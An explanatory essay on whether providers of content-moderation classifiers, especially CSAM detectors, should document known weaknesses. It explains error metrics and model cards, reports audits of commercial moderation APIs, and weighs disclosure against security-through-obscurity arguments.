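# Documenting a content-moderation classifier's known weaknesses: effects on safety, backup safeguards and human review

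## Moderation classifiers, their errors and how these are documented

A content-moderation classifier is a machine-learning model that scores how likely a piece of content, such as a comment, an image or a video, is to break a given rule. Social networks, news sites, file hosts and AI companies run classifiers because human moderation is expensive and hard to scale. Some of these operators build their own, and others get one from a provider, an organisation that supplies the model as a download or through an API (a connection over which the operator sends content and gets scores back). Every classifier makes mistakes, and makes more of them on some kinds of content than on others. It may catch nearly all of one kind of prohibited material and miss much of another. A gap like this is a known weakness once someone has measured it.

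People disagree about what a provider should do with that knowledge. An operator that learns where its classifier does badly can add another safeguard there or send that content to human reviewers. An evader, meaning a person who tries to get prohibited content past moderation, can use documentation of the same weaknesses to avoid detection. Both possibilities matter a great deal when the content is child sexual abuse material (CSAM), and much of the recent argument concerns CSAM classifiers. How much operators or evaders could gain depends on what the measurements contain and how much of them providers document.

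### From content to a flag

Most moderation classifiers learn from examples. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes the traditional method, in which people curate thousands of examples of safe and unsafe content under a policy fixed in advance, and training adjusts the model until its scores separate the two. The model is not given the policy itself, so it tends to be weak on kinds of violation that are rare among the examples. *Automated Content Moderation* (2022), a primer by Chowdhury, a former Facebook risk specialist, names incomplete and biased training data as a source of error that platforms could potentially avoid. Newer models such as gpt-oss-safeguard take the operator's written policy as an input along with the content, so the operator can change the policy without retraining the model.

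A moderation classifier outputs a score, often between 0 and 1, and the system flags any content that scores above a threshold the operator chooses. The operator can change the threshold without a new model. Raising it flags fewer permitted posts but misses more violations. Kayyali (2025), in *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation*, quotes Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, announcing such a change in January 2025, when he said Meta would tune its filters "to require much higher confidence before taking down content".

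Operators also decide what happens to flagged items. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati et al., 2025) describes three common arrangements. A human moderator may see the score and make the decision; the system may decide clear cases and pass on only those near the threshold; or, on sites with few staff, the system may delete whatever it flags. A high score means that an item probably breaks the rule, not that the violation is serious. Jigsaw, the Google unit behind the widely used text classifier Perspective API, warns users that a comment scoring 0.9 is not necessarily more toxic than one scoring 0.7.

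Hash-matching software computes a fingerprint, or hash, from an image or video and compares it with a list of fingerprints of known material. OpenAI's guide for developers, *Build with child safety in mind*, recommends perceptual hashes for CSAM because they still match after a file has been resized or compressed. An operator needs both the software, such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA, and a list from a body such as the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. Hash matching cannot find "novel" CSAM, which has not been identified before and so has no fingerprint on the list. Classifiers are used to find this material. The one Kumari describes in *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings* gives an image a risk score based on its visual characteristics. The main gap in hash matching is clear without testing, because the method misses whatever is not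 on the list, but a classifier's gaps have to be measured to be found.

### Counting the errors

The differences between the three main measures are easiest to see in an invented example. Suppose a classifier checks 1,000,000 items, of which 1,000 break the rule. One part of the traffic, the weak category, holds 20,000 items, including 100 violations. The classifier catches 60% of violations in the weak category and 90% elsewhere. It wrongly flags 1% of permitted items in both parts.

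| | Items | Violating | Caught | Missed | Permitted but flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak category | 20,000 | 100 | 60 | 40 | 199 |
| Rest of the traffic | 980,000 | 900 | 810 | 90 | 9,791 |
| All traffic | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 870 | 130 | 9,990 |

Recall is the share of violating items that the classifier flags. Here it is 870 out of 1,000, or 87%. Overall recall barely reflects the gap in the weak category, which makes up 2% of the traffic but accounts for 40 of the 130 misses, about three in ten. If the classifier caught nothing in that category, overall recall would still be 81%.

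The false positive rate is the share of permitted items that the classifier wrongly flags, in this case 1%. Precision is the share of flagged items that really violate the rule. Unlike the false positive rate, precision depends on how common violations are. A provider might test this classifier on 1,000 violating and 1,000 permitted items. It would flag 870 of the violating items and 10 of the permitted ones, for a precision of about 99%. On the live traffic, the same model at the same threshold flags 870 violations along with 9,990 permitted items, and precision drops to about 8%. An operator that budgets for human review using the test figure will find that its reviewers spend most of their day looking at permitted content.

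Some published figures can be mistaken for recall. In an example that accompanies Chowdhury's primer, Facebook reported that automated tools, rather than user reports, identified 97% of the content it removed as hate speech. That percentage is calculated only from removed content and leaves out hate speech that nobody caught, so it is compatible with almost any recall.

Because operators can change the threshold, providers often publish measures that summarise performance across all possible thresholds. AUC (the area under the ROC curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen violating item scores higher than a randomly chosen permitted one; 50% is no better than chance and 100% is perfect ordering. AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, summarises how much precision the classifier keeps as the threshold falls and recall rises. Precision depends on the share of violations in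 the test set, so AUPRC does too. These measures help in comparing two models on the same data, but an operator cannot use them to work out how many violations it will miss at its own threshold.

### Model cards

The model card is the usual format for documenting a classifier's errors. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, presented at a conference in January 2019, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed that developers release each trained model with a one- or two-page document describing its purpose and performance. They complained that people had discovered systematic errors in commercial systems only after deployment, often because the errors had harmed them. They suggested nine sections: model details, intended use, factors (the groups and conditions across which performance might vary), metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats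 and recommendations.

The main proposal is disaggregation, which means reporting results separately for each relevant group or condition, and for combinations of them, with confidence intervals where possible. In the invented example, a developer would report 60% and 90% separately rather than a combined 87%. Mitchell and colleagues also asked developers to report the decision threshold and the reason for choosing it, ideally with a slider in digital cards that shows how the error rates change with the threshold. For classifiers, they recommended listing four error rates, including the false negative rate, which is 100% minus recall, and the false discovery rate, which is 100% minus precision.

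"Model Cards for Model Reporting" included two sample cards, one of them for a moderation classifier, Perspective's toxicity model. The card listed supporting human moderators as an intended use and ruled out fully automated moderation. It also compared two versions of the model. Version 1 performed poorly on test sentences containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", while version 5's performance was much more even. The paper gave this difference as a reason to update a card with every release. The card cautioned that the test data consisted of synthetic sentences and covered only a small set of very specific comments.

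Mitchell and colleagues expected readers to act on model cards. Software developers could adjust their designs, and people with some technical knowledge could combine models or add rules and constraints. The argument that documentation leads operators to compensate for known weaknesses starts from the same expectation, which Mitchell and colleagues did not test. They left the study of how people interpret and use cards to future work. They also acknowledged that a card's accuracy depends on its author's honesty, and doubted that standardisation could soon prevent misleading cards. They therefore advised combining cards with outside audits and adversarial testing.

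### How much a document can reveal

"Documenting a weakness" can mean anything from reporting one percentage to handing over the model. The options below are ordered from least to most detailed and illustrated with the invented classifier.

| Level of detail | What a reader would get |
|---|---|
| Overall error rates | Recall of 87%, false positive rate of 1% |
| Error rates by group or content type | Recall of 60% in one category and 90% elsewhere |
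| Named failure categories | A description in words of what the missed items have in common |
| Thresholds | The score above which an item gets flagged |
| Failing examples | Some of the 130 missed items themselves |
| The model's weights | The trained model itself, to run privately and without limit |

Thresholds don't quite fit this order because the operator usually sets them, so a provider's card can only give a default or a recommendation. Providers cannot share failing examples of CSAM, because sharing it is illegal. Weights differ from the other items because anyone who has them and a labelled test set can measure the error rates and find failing examples without the provider's help.

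The same goes, to a lesser degree, for anyone who can query the model, but the format of the API's answers matters. François, Péran and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Different Approach to AI Safety* that outsiders cannot compute average precision for an API that withholds its probability scores. A provider that returns only "flagged" or "not flagged" limits what others can learn, whatever its model card contains.

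### What providers have written down

Surveys of model cards in general suggest that most lack information about limitations and evaluation. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) covered 32,111 cards on Hugging Face, the largest public repository of models. Only 17.4% had a filled-in limitations section and 15.4% an evaluation section, while 74.3% had a training section. *Model Hubs and Beyond* (2025) manually inspected 500 cards and found that 96% lacked the element on bias, risks and limitations and about 74% had no information about evaluation.

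Later samples of model cards seem to include sections on safety or limitations more often, but the content of those sections does not seem much better. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, analysed the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models as of January 2026. All but two had a card, and 75.2% had safety-specific fields. But the safety sections often consisted of general disclaimers, such as a warning that the model may generate harmful content, with no observed failure modes and no account of how anyone had tested for them. A model's popularity did not predict how much its developer disclosed. The 100 cards reviewed for *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) also mentioned limitations often but rarely in depth. A keyword check in *Learning From the Best* (2026) found sections on intended use, limitations,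 risk or misuse in 12 of 18 popular cards. These numbers should not be read as a trend, because the samples and criteria differ. They also cover models of every kind, and only a small share of those are moderation classifiers.

The best evidence on moderation services is an audit by Hartmann and colleagues. They tested five commercial text-moderation APIs, from Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Jigsaw (Perspective), with about five million queries drawn from four public hate speech datasets. Civil Comments and HateXplain contain mostly explicit material, while SBIC and ToxiGen focus on implicit hate speech, which demeans a group through stereotype, irony or insinuation without using slurs. The team measured error rates overall and for eight target groups, then swapped identity words in otherwise identical sentences to see whether the score changed. They also traced which words caused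 the errors and coded about 2,000 of them by hand.

The gap between explicit and implicit material appears for every provider. The table shows the share of hateful items each service missed and the share of acceptable items it flagged, on one dataset of each kind.

| Service | Missed, Civil Comments (explicit) | Missed, SBIC (implicit) | Wrongly flagged, Civil Comments | Wrongly flagged, SBIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
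| Amazon Comprehend | 8.1% | 25.1% | 7.5% | 12.9% |
| Google Natural Language | 1.8% | 22.4% | 58.4% | 50.3% |
| Microsoft Azure Content Moderator | 28.1% | 42.0% | 20.4% | 32.0% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 25.6% | 53.4% | 17.1% | 9.0% |
| Perspective API | 20.9% | 55.0% | 3.3% | 21.8% |

On ToxiGen, which is partly machine-written, Perspective missed 75.4% of the toxic items. Google's service had a low miss rate on explicit comments, but it also flagged more than half of the acceptable comments. The services over-moderated replies that condemn hate speech, slurs that a group has reclaimed, and neutral statements mentioning Black, Jewish, Muslim or LGBTQIA+ people. In the worst case, Google's service flagged 385 of 400 ToxiGen items about Jewish people, though only 200 were toxic. Hartmann and colleagues trace much of this to the models' heavy reliance on identity words. These words raise the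 scores of harmless sentences, while implicit hate speech that lacks them is easier to miss. The services were also more likely to miss hate speech against disabled, Asian and Latinx people.

The datasets are half hateful and half acceptable, so precision measured on them would be a poor guide to precision on live traffic. Some of the labels are also disputable. When two of the authors reread a sample of the missed items, they judged 7% to 12% of them, depending on the service, not hateful at all, and were unsure about another 12% to 18%. Disputed labels could inflate the miss rates, but they are unlikely to account for differences as large as Perspective's 21% against 55%. The tests covered only English text and ran from March to August 2024. At least one of the models has since been replaced by a newer one.

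Hartmann and colleagues then checked each provider's documentation against the headings of a model card. They found no performance measures, statement of intended use, guidance on thresholds or caveats in Amazon's or Microsoft's documentation. Google defined its content categories but left users to choose thresholds and disclaimed responsibility for how anyone used the scores. OpenAI published performance measures and a tutorial, and advised users to choose thresholds carefully but didn't explain how. Only Perspective provided information under nearly every heading.

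Even Perspective's cards, though their figures were accurate, did not warn operators about implicit hate speech, the weakness that mattered most in the audit. Jigsaw reported an AUC of 0.97 to 0.99 on its own held-out test data. The auditors also got 0.97 on Civil Comments, a dataset Jigsaw had published, but between 0.70 and 0.83 on the other three datasets. They needed only ordinary customer access to identify named categories of failure, though some of the analyses took two weeks of continuous requests. According to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service ends on 31 December 2026 with no direct migration support, so operators that move to another classifier will have to learn its weaknesses without that help.

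OpenAI has handled this task very differently in two documents. *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) is a four-page note on the model behind its free Moderation API, dated 2 June 2026, some twenty months after the model's release. Its only table of results gives an AUPRC for each of 13 policy categories, from 0.950 for sexual content to 0.637 for threatening harassment. This is in a sense the second level of detail, but the policy categories don't identify the specific kinds of content on which the model is weak. Threatening harassment may score lower because it is harder for the model, or just because it is rarer in the test data, which also affects AUPRC. In either case, an operator can't tell from the table which threats the model misses.

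The note contains no recall figures, no precision figures at any threshold and no recommended thresholds. The model accepts images in six of the categories, but the results are for text only. OpenAI mentions improved accuracy across forty languages without giving a figure for any of them, and acknowledges possible bias towards "certain demographic attributes" without naming them. For child safety, the most useful limitation is in the table of categories, where sexual content involving minors is marked "text only". The plain warning that the Moderation API is no substitute for dedicated CSAM detection appears separately, in OpenAI's child-safety guide. Fuller reporting is evidently possible, because in the system card for ChatGPT Images 2.0 OpenAI defines recall and separates the share of violating images caught by the prompt check from the share caught by the image check.

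The other document, OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), has a short "Limitations" section that lists two weaknesses, both of which an operator can act on. The first is that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labelled examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, so it may be worth training one for complex risks. The second is that the model is slow and expensive to run on all content. OpenAI handles the same problem with its internal version by using smaller, faster classifiers to select which content the large model examines. In some cases, it runs the large model in the background and intervenes afterwards.

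The headline scores in that report are low, at 46.3% for the larger model and 43.6% for the smaller. However, OpenAI gave the models several policies at once and counted an item as correct only if every label matched, which is a much harsher test than recall on a single rule. The report does not break down classification errors by kind of content. Its tables by harm category and by language come from tests of the models as chatbots, a use that OpenAI advises against. But the weights are public, which is the most detailed level of disclosure, so an operator can find out which threats or hate speech gpt-oss-safeguard misses if it can assemble labelled examples and spare the staff to run the test.

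## The case for publishing a classifier's weaknesses

An operator that suspects a gap in a hate speech classifier can collect examples and test it, but it can't do this with a CSAM classifier because possessing the images is a crime in most countries. Its reviewers can count how many of the flagged images are CSAM, but they have no good way of counting the ones the classifier missed. The operator depends on the provider for that information, and providers of CSAM classifiers have published very little.

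In *Why AI ‘Model Cards’ Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* (April 2026), François, Mitchell and colleagues argued that providers should document every child-safety model they supply. Mitchell was the lead author of the original model card proposal. François and Rao, another co-author, help run ROOST, a non-profit that distributes free moderation software. The article is an opinion piece, and its claims about what goes wrong inside safety teams rest on the authors' experience, without counts or named cases.

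### Two ways of finding new material

Providers detect novel CSAM in two main ways. Some train a classifier on confirmed CSAM, which is images verified by a body such as the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC). Others combine a model that detects nudity with a model that estimates age, and treat a positive result from both as a sign of abuse material. The second approach does not require training on illegal images.

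François and colleagues say that a model trained on confirmed material can pick up a broader range of indicators, while the combined system misses abuse images that don't fit its two signals. The combined system also inherits the errors of both models. If each model catches 90% of what it should and their errors are independent, the combined system catches 81%. If the age estimates are worse for some groups of children, detection will be worse for those children too.

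According to the article, an engineer choosing between products typically can't find out which approach a vendor uses. The engineer also can't learn how often the model misses AI-generated images, whether it does worse on video than on stills, or how its errors vary with gender and skin tone. The claim about approaches is a little too sweeping. Thorn, a non-profit that sells one of the main classifiers, states on its product page, *Expert-backed solutions for CSE text and CSAM detection*, that it trained its models partly on data from NCMEC's reporting line. In July, Thorn (2026) added optional labels for nudity and apparent maturity to its results, so one product can now supply both kinds of signal. But an operator who knows how a provider built a model still doesn't know how often it fails.

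As a result, François and colleagues write, teams set thresholds incorrectly, assign reviewers to the wrong work, lose confidence in their tools and sometimes abandon them. An operator that had seen only the invented classifier's 99% precision on test data, for example, could reasonably conclude that the product was broken when precision fell to 8% on live traffic. The article reports that organisations "routinely give up" on child-safety tools because they can't evaluate or integrate them, but it doesn't say how many.

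### What an informed team could do

A team that knows where its classifier underperforms can add safeguards or send the affected content to human reviewers. François and colleagues say the team can also change the platform so that less depends on automatic detection. They give no example of such a change, but an operator might stop adults from sending images to teenagers they don't know.

The invented classifier illustrates how much knowing about a weak category could help reviewers. It leaves 989,140 items unflagged, of which 130 are violations, so reviewers who sampled the unflagged items at random would look at about 7,600 for each violation they found. If they knew about the weak category, they could search its 19,741 unflagged items, which include 40 violations, and would look at about 490 for each one. That is still a lot of work, but roughly fifteen times less. The reduction depends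 on whether the operator can identify items in the weak category before anyone looks at them, which is simple if the category is video and much harder if it is, say, images of the youngest children.

The same reasoning applies to other child-safety models. François and colleagues point out that a grooming detector, which looks for adults building up a child's trust in order to abuse them, may have been trained on real conversations, synthetic ones or a single platform's data. An operator whose users write in several languages needs to know which. Self-harm detectors hurt vulnerable young people both when they miss cases and when they flag too much, because excessive flagging puts these young people under surveillance when they look for support.

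This argument requires telling operators about the classifier's weaknesses, including operators still choosing a product, but it doesn't require telling the public. Operators would need error rates by type of content, written descriptions of failure categories and some guidance on thresholds.

The article's claim about lawmakers is weaker. It says that a lack of technical transparency has halted a number of child-safety programmes in the EU. *Europe Can Protect Children Online Without Surveillance or Age Bans* (Becheva, 2026) recounts that a temporary exemption letting platforms voluntarily scan private messages expired in April 2026. Lawmakers have fought over what should replace it. According to The Brussels Times' *Nearly 600 researchers urge EU to reject 'Chat Control' proposal*, 594 researchers had signed an open letter by 1 December arguing that detection tools are unreliable and that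 an error rate of a few percentage points would expose millions of people's data. Published error rates would give both sides firmer evidence about accuracy. However, the signatories also want scanning limited to suspects identified by a judicial authority, and no error rate, however low, would meet that objection.

### Why providers have kept quiet

François and colleagues attribute the silence mainly to the market. Developers of general-purpose models compete for users, who need reliable information to choose between similar products, so openness about performance became a selling point. There has been little such competition in child safety. Fewer than five commercial classifiers for novel CSAM exist, and platforms that disclose which outside classifier they use nearly always name Thorn's Safer or Google's Content Safety API. There are also few buyers, and switching classifiers is expensive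 for them.

Other documents support this description of the market. OpenAI names the same two products in its child-safety guide for developers and has used Thorn's classifier to check uploads for novel CSAM. Thorn (2026) reports that 86 companies used its CSAM detection products in the first half of 2026, processing about 1.1 trillion files. A single undocumented weakness in a product this widely used would affect dozens of platforms.

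Whether competition would fix the problem is less clear. Hugging Face is about as competitive as a market for models gets, yet most of its model cards contain little about limitations, and in Chae and colleagues' sample the cards for popular models were no better in this respect. In text moderation, test data is legal to hold and several large companies compete, yet Hartmann and colleagues found no performance measures in Amazon's or Microsoft's documentation.

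Schneier, a security expert, would argue that pressure from buyers is partly a result of disclosure. In June 2004 the US Department of Homeland Security urged regulators to keep reports of telephone network outages secret, because it feared terrorists would use them to choose targets. Schneier (2004) replied in *The Non-Security of Secrecy* that public reporting forces telephone companies to improve, because customers can compare them, and that without disclosure "companies can hide their weaknesses". On this view, buyers can't exert pressure until they have figures to compare. To provide those figures, every provider would have to report the same measures to every potential buyer, which in practice comes close to publication.

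The second part of the explanation is what François and colleagues call a "tragedy of first movers". A provider that published a recall of 87% would face questions about the 13% its classifier missed, while a rival with an unpublished recall of 70% would face none. Each provider may be willing to publish if the others do, but none wants to go first, so nobody publishes. The law makes this worse by leaving providers without a shared test set on which to produce comparable figures. The article proposes that providers start with imperfect evaluations and describe their limits, and that trusted bodies later test models on closed servers. *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026), which shares three of the five authors from April, adds that companies fear criticism and even legal liability.

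Providers may also describe a commercial motive as a security one. *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons* distinguishes between withholding information because attackers would exploit it and withholding it because competitors would. An outsider who hears only that "disclosure would help offenders" can't tell which reason led the provider to withhold information.

In November 2026 OpenAI, a newcomer to this market, released a CSAM image classifier with what ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) calls the first model card for such a classifier. This fits the market explanation fairly well, because OpenAI had no established customers to lose and gives the classifier free of charge to organisations it approves. ROOST is trying to pressure other providers through its moderation tool, Coop, which displays a model card for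 every outside classifier connected to it and leaves the fields visibly empty if the provider has supplied nothing. According to Rodriguez and colleagues, no other provider had followed by 24 November, though little more than a week had passed.

### Evaders and Kerckhoffs's principle

François and colleagues call the worry about evaders legitimate. Drawing on computer security, they respond that adversaries discover hidden weaknesses for themselves, so "relying solely on" concealment does more harm than good. They recommend defence in depth, which means designing a system so that no single failure defeats it. They offer no evidence about people who distribute CSAM, so their argument depends on how well the comparison with computer security holds.

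The idea goes back to Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch cryptographer who wrote in 1883 that a military cipher should not require secrecy and should cause no trouble if the enemy got hold of it. Modern cryptographers publish their algorithms and keep only the key secret. Schneier explains that a key is short and easy to change, but nobody can make a leaked algorithm secret again. He applies the same thinking to software flaws. Before researchers routinely published them, he says, companies denied they existed and didn't bother to fix them. Bellovin and Bush (2002), in *Security Through Obscurity Dangerous*, add that when experts withhold a flaw, other defenders get no chance to work on it. They cite a weakness in the internet's domain name system that attackers could learn of long before most defenders did.

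These arguments don't establish a duty to publish. Kerckhoffs's principle requires designing a system so that disclosing how it works does no harm, but it doesn't require anyone to disclose it, as Security Boulevard's *Crypto* (2009) explains. Secrecy can still be useful as an extra obstacle. Steven Bellovin, who also warned against withholding flaws, gives an example in a comment reproduced in *Kerckhoffs' Principle*. British codebreakers attacking the German Enigma machine lost time because they didn't know how its keyboard was wired to its rotors.

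Eugene Spafford, who helped to popularise the slogan "no security through obscurity", thinks people misuse it. In *Security Through Obscurity*, a post on the blog of CERIAS, Purdue University's security research centre, he writes that obscurity makes attackers work harder and that the probing it forces on them can give them away. He also thinks that people who publish flaws to force a fix often make the public less safe. He objects to secrecy as the primary protection, because determined attackers will eventually find the flaw. He recommends several levels of protection, so that a system can tolerate a disclosed flaw until someone fixes it. François and colleagues propose the same remedy, though Spafford is much more sceptical about publication than they are.

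A classifier on its own fails Kerckhoffs's test. A cipher stays secure after its designers publish it because the key is still secret, but no key protects a classifier's weak category. Anyone who learns the category knows what the classifier tends to miss. The nearest thing to a key is the threshold, which each operator sets for itself and can change quickly. An operator that keeps its threshold private is therefore acting in the spirit of the principle. A weak category usually comes from the training data and may last until the provider retrains the model, so an operator would be unwise to assume that evaders will never find it. But that doesn't mean the provider should announce it while nothing else covers the gap.

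Defence in depth makes publication tolerable where other safeguards already catch what the classifier misses. But according to the April article, operators can't build those safeguards because nobody has told them where the gaps are. If so, many operators will also have no safeguard against those gaps on the day a provider publishes them. A provider could reduce this exposure by telling operators before the public, which the article doesn't discuss. In a comment on CERIAS's post, Simson Garfinkel made a related point, saying that open-source software is safer than secret code only if people take the time to find the flaws and get them fixed.

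Whether publication helps on balance depends on facts about each system. Swire (2004) tries to identify those facts in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, starting from the observation that computer scientists say there is no security through obscurity while soldiers say that loose lips sink ships. One variable in his model is how much an attacker learns from each attempt, as Shostack + Friends Blog's *Swire on Disclosure* (2004) explains. Secrecy helps little if evaders learn a lot each time, because they will soon know the weaknesses anyway, but it helps a great deal if they learn almost nothing, as when the target of surveillance can't tell whether anyone is listening. François and colleagues assume that evaders learn a lot from each attempt on a classifier. They may be right, but that doesn't follow from Kerckhoffs's principle.

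### Who is protected less well

Unlike the arguments so far, the argument from accountability does not depend on publication leading to better moderation. If a classifier misses more abuse images of some children than of others, it protects those children less, and neither they nor their parents chose the classifier or can observe its errors.

Rodriguez and colleagues make this argument about OpenAI's new classifier, which caught a much smaller share of the abuse images tagged as showing Black children than of those tagged with other racial groups. They credit OpenAI with making the disparity visible and say people should now expect the company to investigate the causes and show improvement. They think other CSAM classifiers probably have similar disparities, since researchers have found them in text moderation and image filtering for years, but nobody outside the companies can check.

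They also expect publicity to reduce the disparities, citing research on other kinds of image recognition in which greater transparency led to less racial bias. This research is some evidence that providers respond to public criticism, but it is weaker evidence about the risks of publicity, because nobody can learn how to get prohibited images past a filter from a report that a face recognition system misidentifies some groups.

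People whom a classifier wrongly flags have a similar claim. A false match on a family photograph can expose a private image to a stranger and put an innocent parent under suspicion, so providers would have to publish false positive rates as well as recall, both broken down by group. Accountability requires telling the public, because a confidential report to operators would not reach the children and families who are owed an explanation. It doesn't require publishing thresholds, failing examples or the model's weights.

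## The case for keeping a classifier's weaknesses secret

Most arguments for secrecy come from disputes over laws that would make platforms explain how they moderate. People who make these arguments rarely mention a classifier's error rates, but their main reason is that abusive users will read whatever a platform publishes and adapt to it. A provider could give the same reason for keeping its classifier's error rates secret.

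### What abusers could learn

NetChoice, a trade association of internet companies, makes a typical argument for secrecy in *California's Online Transparency Law Hands Scammers a Blueprint to Flood Your Feed*, which attacks California's AB 587. The law requires social media companies to explain how their automated systems enforce the rules and to report how many users saw an item before the company acted on it. Companies must also publish any change in how they interpret their terms before applying it. NetChoice says this much detail would allow abusers to reverse-engineer the whole moderation process. It points out that banks don't tell the public how they detect fraud, and that platforms likewise keep confidential how many posts mark an account as a spammer.

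A number like that stops being useful once spammers know it. The objection to advance notice is also sound, because announcing each change beforehand gives abusers time to prepare. But NetChoice doesn't explain how a count of past views would help anyone get prohibited content through, and it's hard to see how it could.

*Avoiding Mandatory Transparency's Pitfalls in Online Safety Legislation* (Pfefferkorn, 2023) applies the argument to child protection. Pfefferkorn, then at the Stanford Internet Observatory, sympathises with calls for transparency and knows from research how hard it is to get information out of technology companies. But Pfefferkorn writes that people who sexually exploit children online tend to be skilled at avoiding detection, and that explaining an anti-abuse system to them is like giving a bank's blueprints to a robber. For this reason, Microsoft licenses PhotoDNA only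 under nondisclosure agreements. After digital forensics vendors accidentally leaked the software, two researchers showed that they could produce low-quality reconstructions of images in its database.

The leak shows that secrecy about a child-safety tool can protect children, including those in the images. However, the leak exposed the working software, which reveals far more than a statement of how often the tool fails. Pfefferkorn also urges lawmakers to ask platform staff how abusive users probe platforms' systems for loopholes. François and colleagues would see this probing as a sign that evaders can find the gaps without a model card.

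Neither NetChoice nor Pfefferkorn measures how much abusers gain from disclosure. Economists have also assumed that disclosure helps abusers. Kominers and Shapiro (2024), in *Content Moderation with Opaque Policies*, write that exposing a platform's full policies "could allow bad actors to find and exploit vulnerabilities". They support this with a footnote, in which they say Twitter held back some code for this reason when it published part of its recommendation algorithm in 2023.

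Kominers and Shapiro's own model is about a drawback of secrecy. Users who don't trust a moderator whose policy they can't see may take the blocking of a false claim as evidence that it is true. This problem doesn't arise for content that directly enables harm, such as a home address, or that harms people who see it. CSAM is much closer to such content than to a false claim, so this drawback gives child-safety providers little reason to be open. But the model is about what users know of a policy, and it doesn't include an operator trying to compensate for a classifier's errors.

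### Doctorow and Muffett

In August 2022 Cory Doctorow, a writer and digital rights campaigner, attacked this kind of secrecy in *Content moderation is a security problem*, a post on his site, Pluralistic. He argues that because moderation has attackers and defenders, it should follow the security engineers' rule that a defence must not depend on hiding how it works. Technology companies would never use a secret encryption algorithm that no hostile expert had examined, he says, yet companies like Facebook keep secret both their moderation rules and the tools that detect violations.

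Doctorow accepts that secrecy stops some attackers but argues that it helps the most capable ones, who learn a system's defects while its users remain unaware of them. A burglar who can open hotel safes wants that kept secret, because guests would otherwise stop putting their valuables in the safes. On social media, harassers have far more time than their victims to work out the hidden rules by trial and error. A harasser can goad someone into breaking a rule they have never seen, then report the violation and get them suspended. Doctorow wants platforms to adopt the Santa Clara Principles, a set of standards for transparent and accountable moderation.

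Alec Muffett, a security engineer who had written abuse-detection software at Facebook, replied to Doctorow the same month in *Abuse Prevention is Tradecraft*. He first corrects Doctorow by pointing out that Facebook publishes its rules at great length, including old versions. He agrees that Facebook keeps its detection methods secret and thinks it is right to do so.

Muffett distinguishes security through obscurity from what he calls information asymmetry. His example of obscurity is a spare key under the doormat, where learning one fact defeats the whole defence. He says abuse detection works by adding up many signals, and staff adjust the methods from week to week. He compares the signals to "tells" in poker, the habits that give away a player's hand. A tell is useful to an opponent only while the player doesn't know about it. If platforms published full details of how they detect abuse,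 Muffett expects abuse would surge and governments would demand illiberal remedies such as digital identity cards.

He concedes that abusers can infer the rules well enough to act with some impunity. He sees this as a reason for finer-grained and better-funded moderation, ideally with the participation of the communities concerned. He also accepts that platforms might share more of their tells with each other, and notes that they already discuss detection techniques at industry conferences. He points out that Facebook and eleven other companies had endorsed the Santa Clara Principles, but he dislikes the newer version's requirement for detailed data about removed posts, which he thinks could expose the people who wrote them.

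A reader objected in a comment below the post that Facebook enforces different rules from the ones it publishes. Muffett repeated in reply that abuse prevention needs some secrecy, but he didn't dispute the difference. The difference matters for Doctorow's argument about victims, because a published rule doesn't help someone whom moderators punish under another one.

Doctorow has the better argument about rules. People can't follow rules they don't know, and Muffett defends Facebook by saying it publishes them. The industry's own child-safety body, Tech Coalition, agrees, at least for generative AI. Its *Transparency Reporting for Generative AI* calls a description of a company's policies on child sexual exploitation "critical". A contributor to Techdirt (2018) similarly argued that publishing a moderation team's playbook may help people acting in bad faith, but that this isn't reason enough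 to keep it confidential.

Muffett is more convincing on detection signals. In a comment under his post, he compares information asymmetry to a password. The comparison is good because Kerckhoffs's principle allows a defender to keep a secret that is easy to replace. Doctorow can reply that capable abusers will discover the signals anyway, but much of what they learn will soon be out of date if staff keep changing the methods.

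Neither of them discusses measured error rates, which differ from signals in two ways. First, a signal may stop working once abusers know about it, but publishing a recall of 60% doesn't reduce the classifier's ability to catch that 60%. An evader learns where detection was already poor. Second, an error rate may stay accurate until the provider retrains the model. Muffett's argument about preserving a signal's value therefore doesn't apply to error rates.

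Publishing error rates could lead evaders to shift to the category where the classifier is weakest. The invented classifier misses 130 of 1,000 violations when 100 of them fall in the weak category, but it would miss 400 if all 1,000 did. That is a worst case, since not everyone who shares prohibited material will read a model card or be able to change what they share.

Doctorow's hotel safe is a closer comparison for error rates. Operators, like the hotel's guests, rely on a defence without knowing that some people can defeat it. But a guest who learns this can stop using the safe, whereas an operator that stopped using its classifier would catch even less, so it needs an additional safeguard. The Santa Clara Principles themselves say that companies should use automated processes only when confidence in them is sufficiently high, and outsiders can hardly judge this without error rates.

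### Classifier weaknesses and software bugs

The security field's preference for disclosure comes largely from experience with software bugs. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, explain why publishing a bug often helps defenders. The company responsible can usually write a patch within weeks, the patch fully removes the flaw, and automatic updates deliver it to everyone. Researchers normally warn the company before they tell the public, so a patch is ready in time. Attackers also have a good chance of finding the bug on their own.

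A classifier's weakness usually takes longer to fix. The provider has to collect examples of what the model misses, label them, retrain the model and check that it hasn't become worse at something else. With CSAM, only organisations that may lawfully handle the images can do this work. According to Ars Technica's *AI trained on real child sex abuse images to detect new CSAM* (2024), Thorn aims to retrain its models "at a regular cadence" to reduce errors of both kinds. A weakness that Thorn found between rounds could remain for months, and a published description of it would stay accurate until it was fixed. François and colleagues would reply that operators can compensate without waiting for a new model, which is a good answer for operators with the staff and tools to do so.

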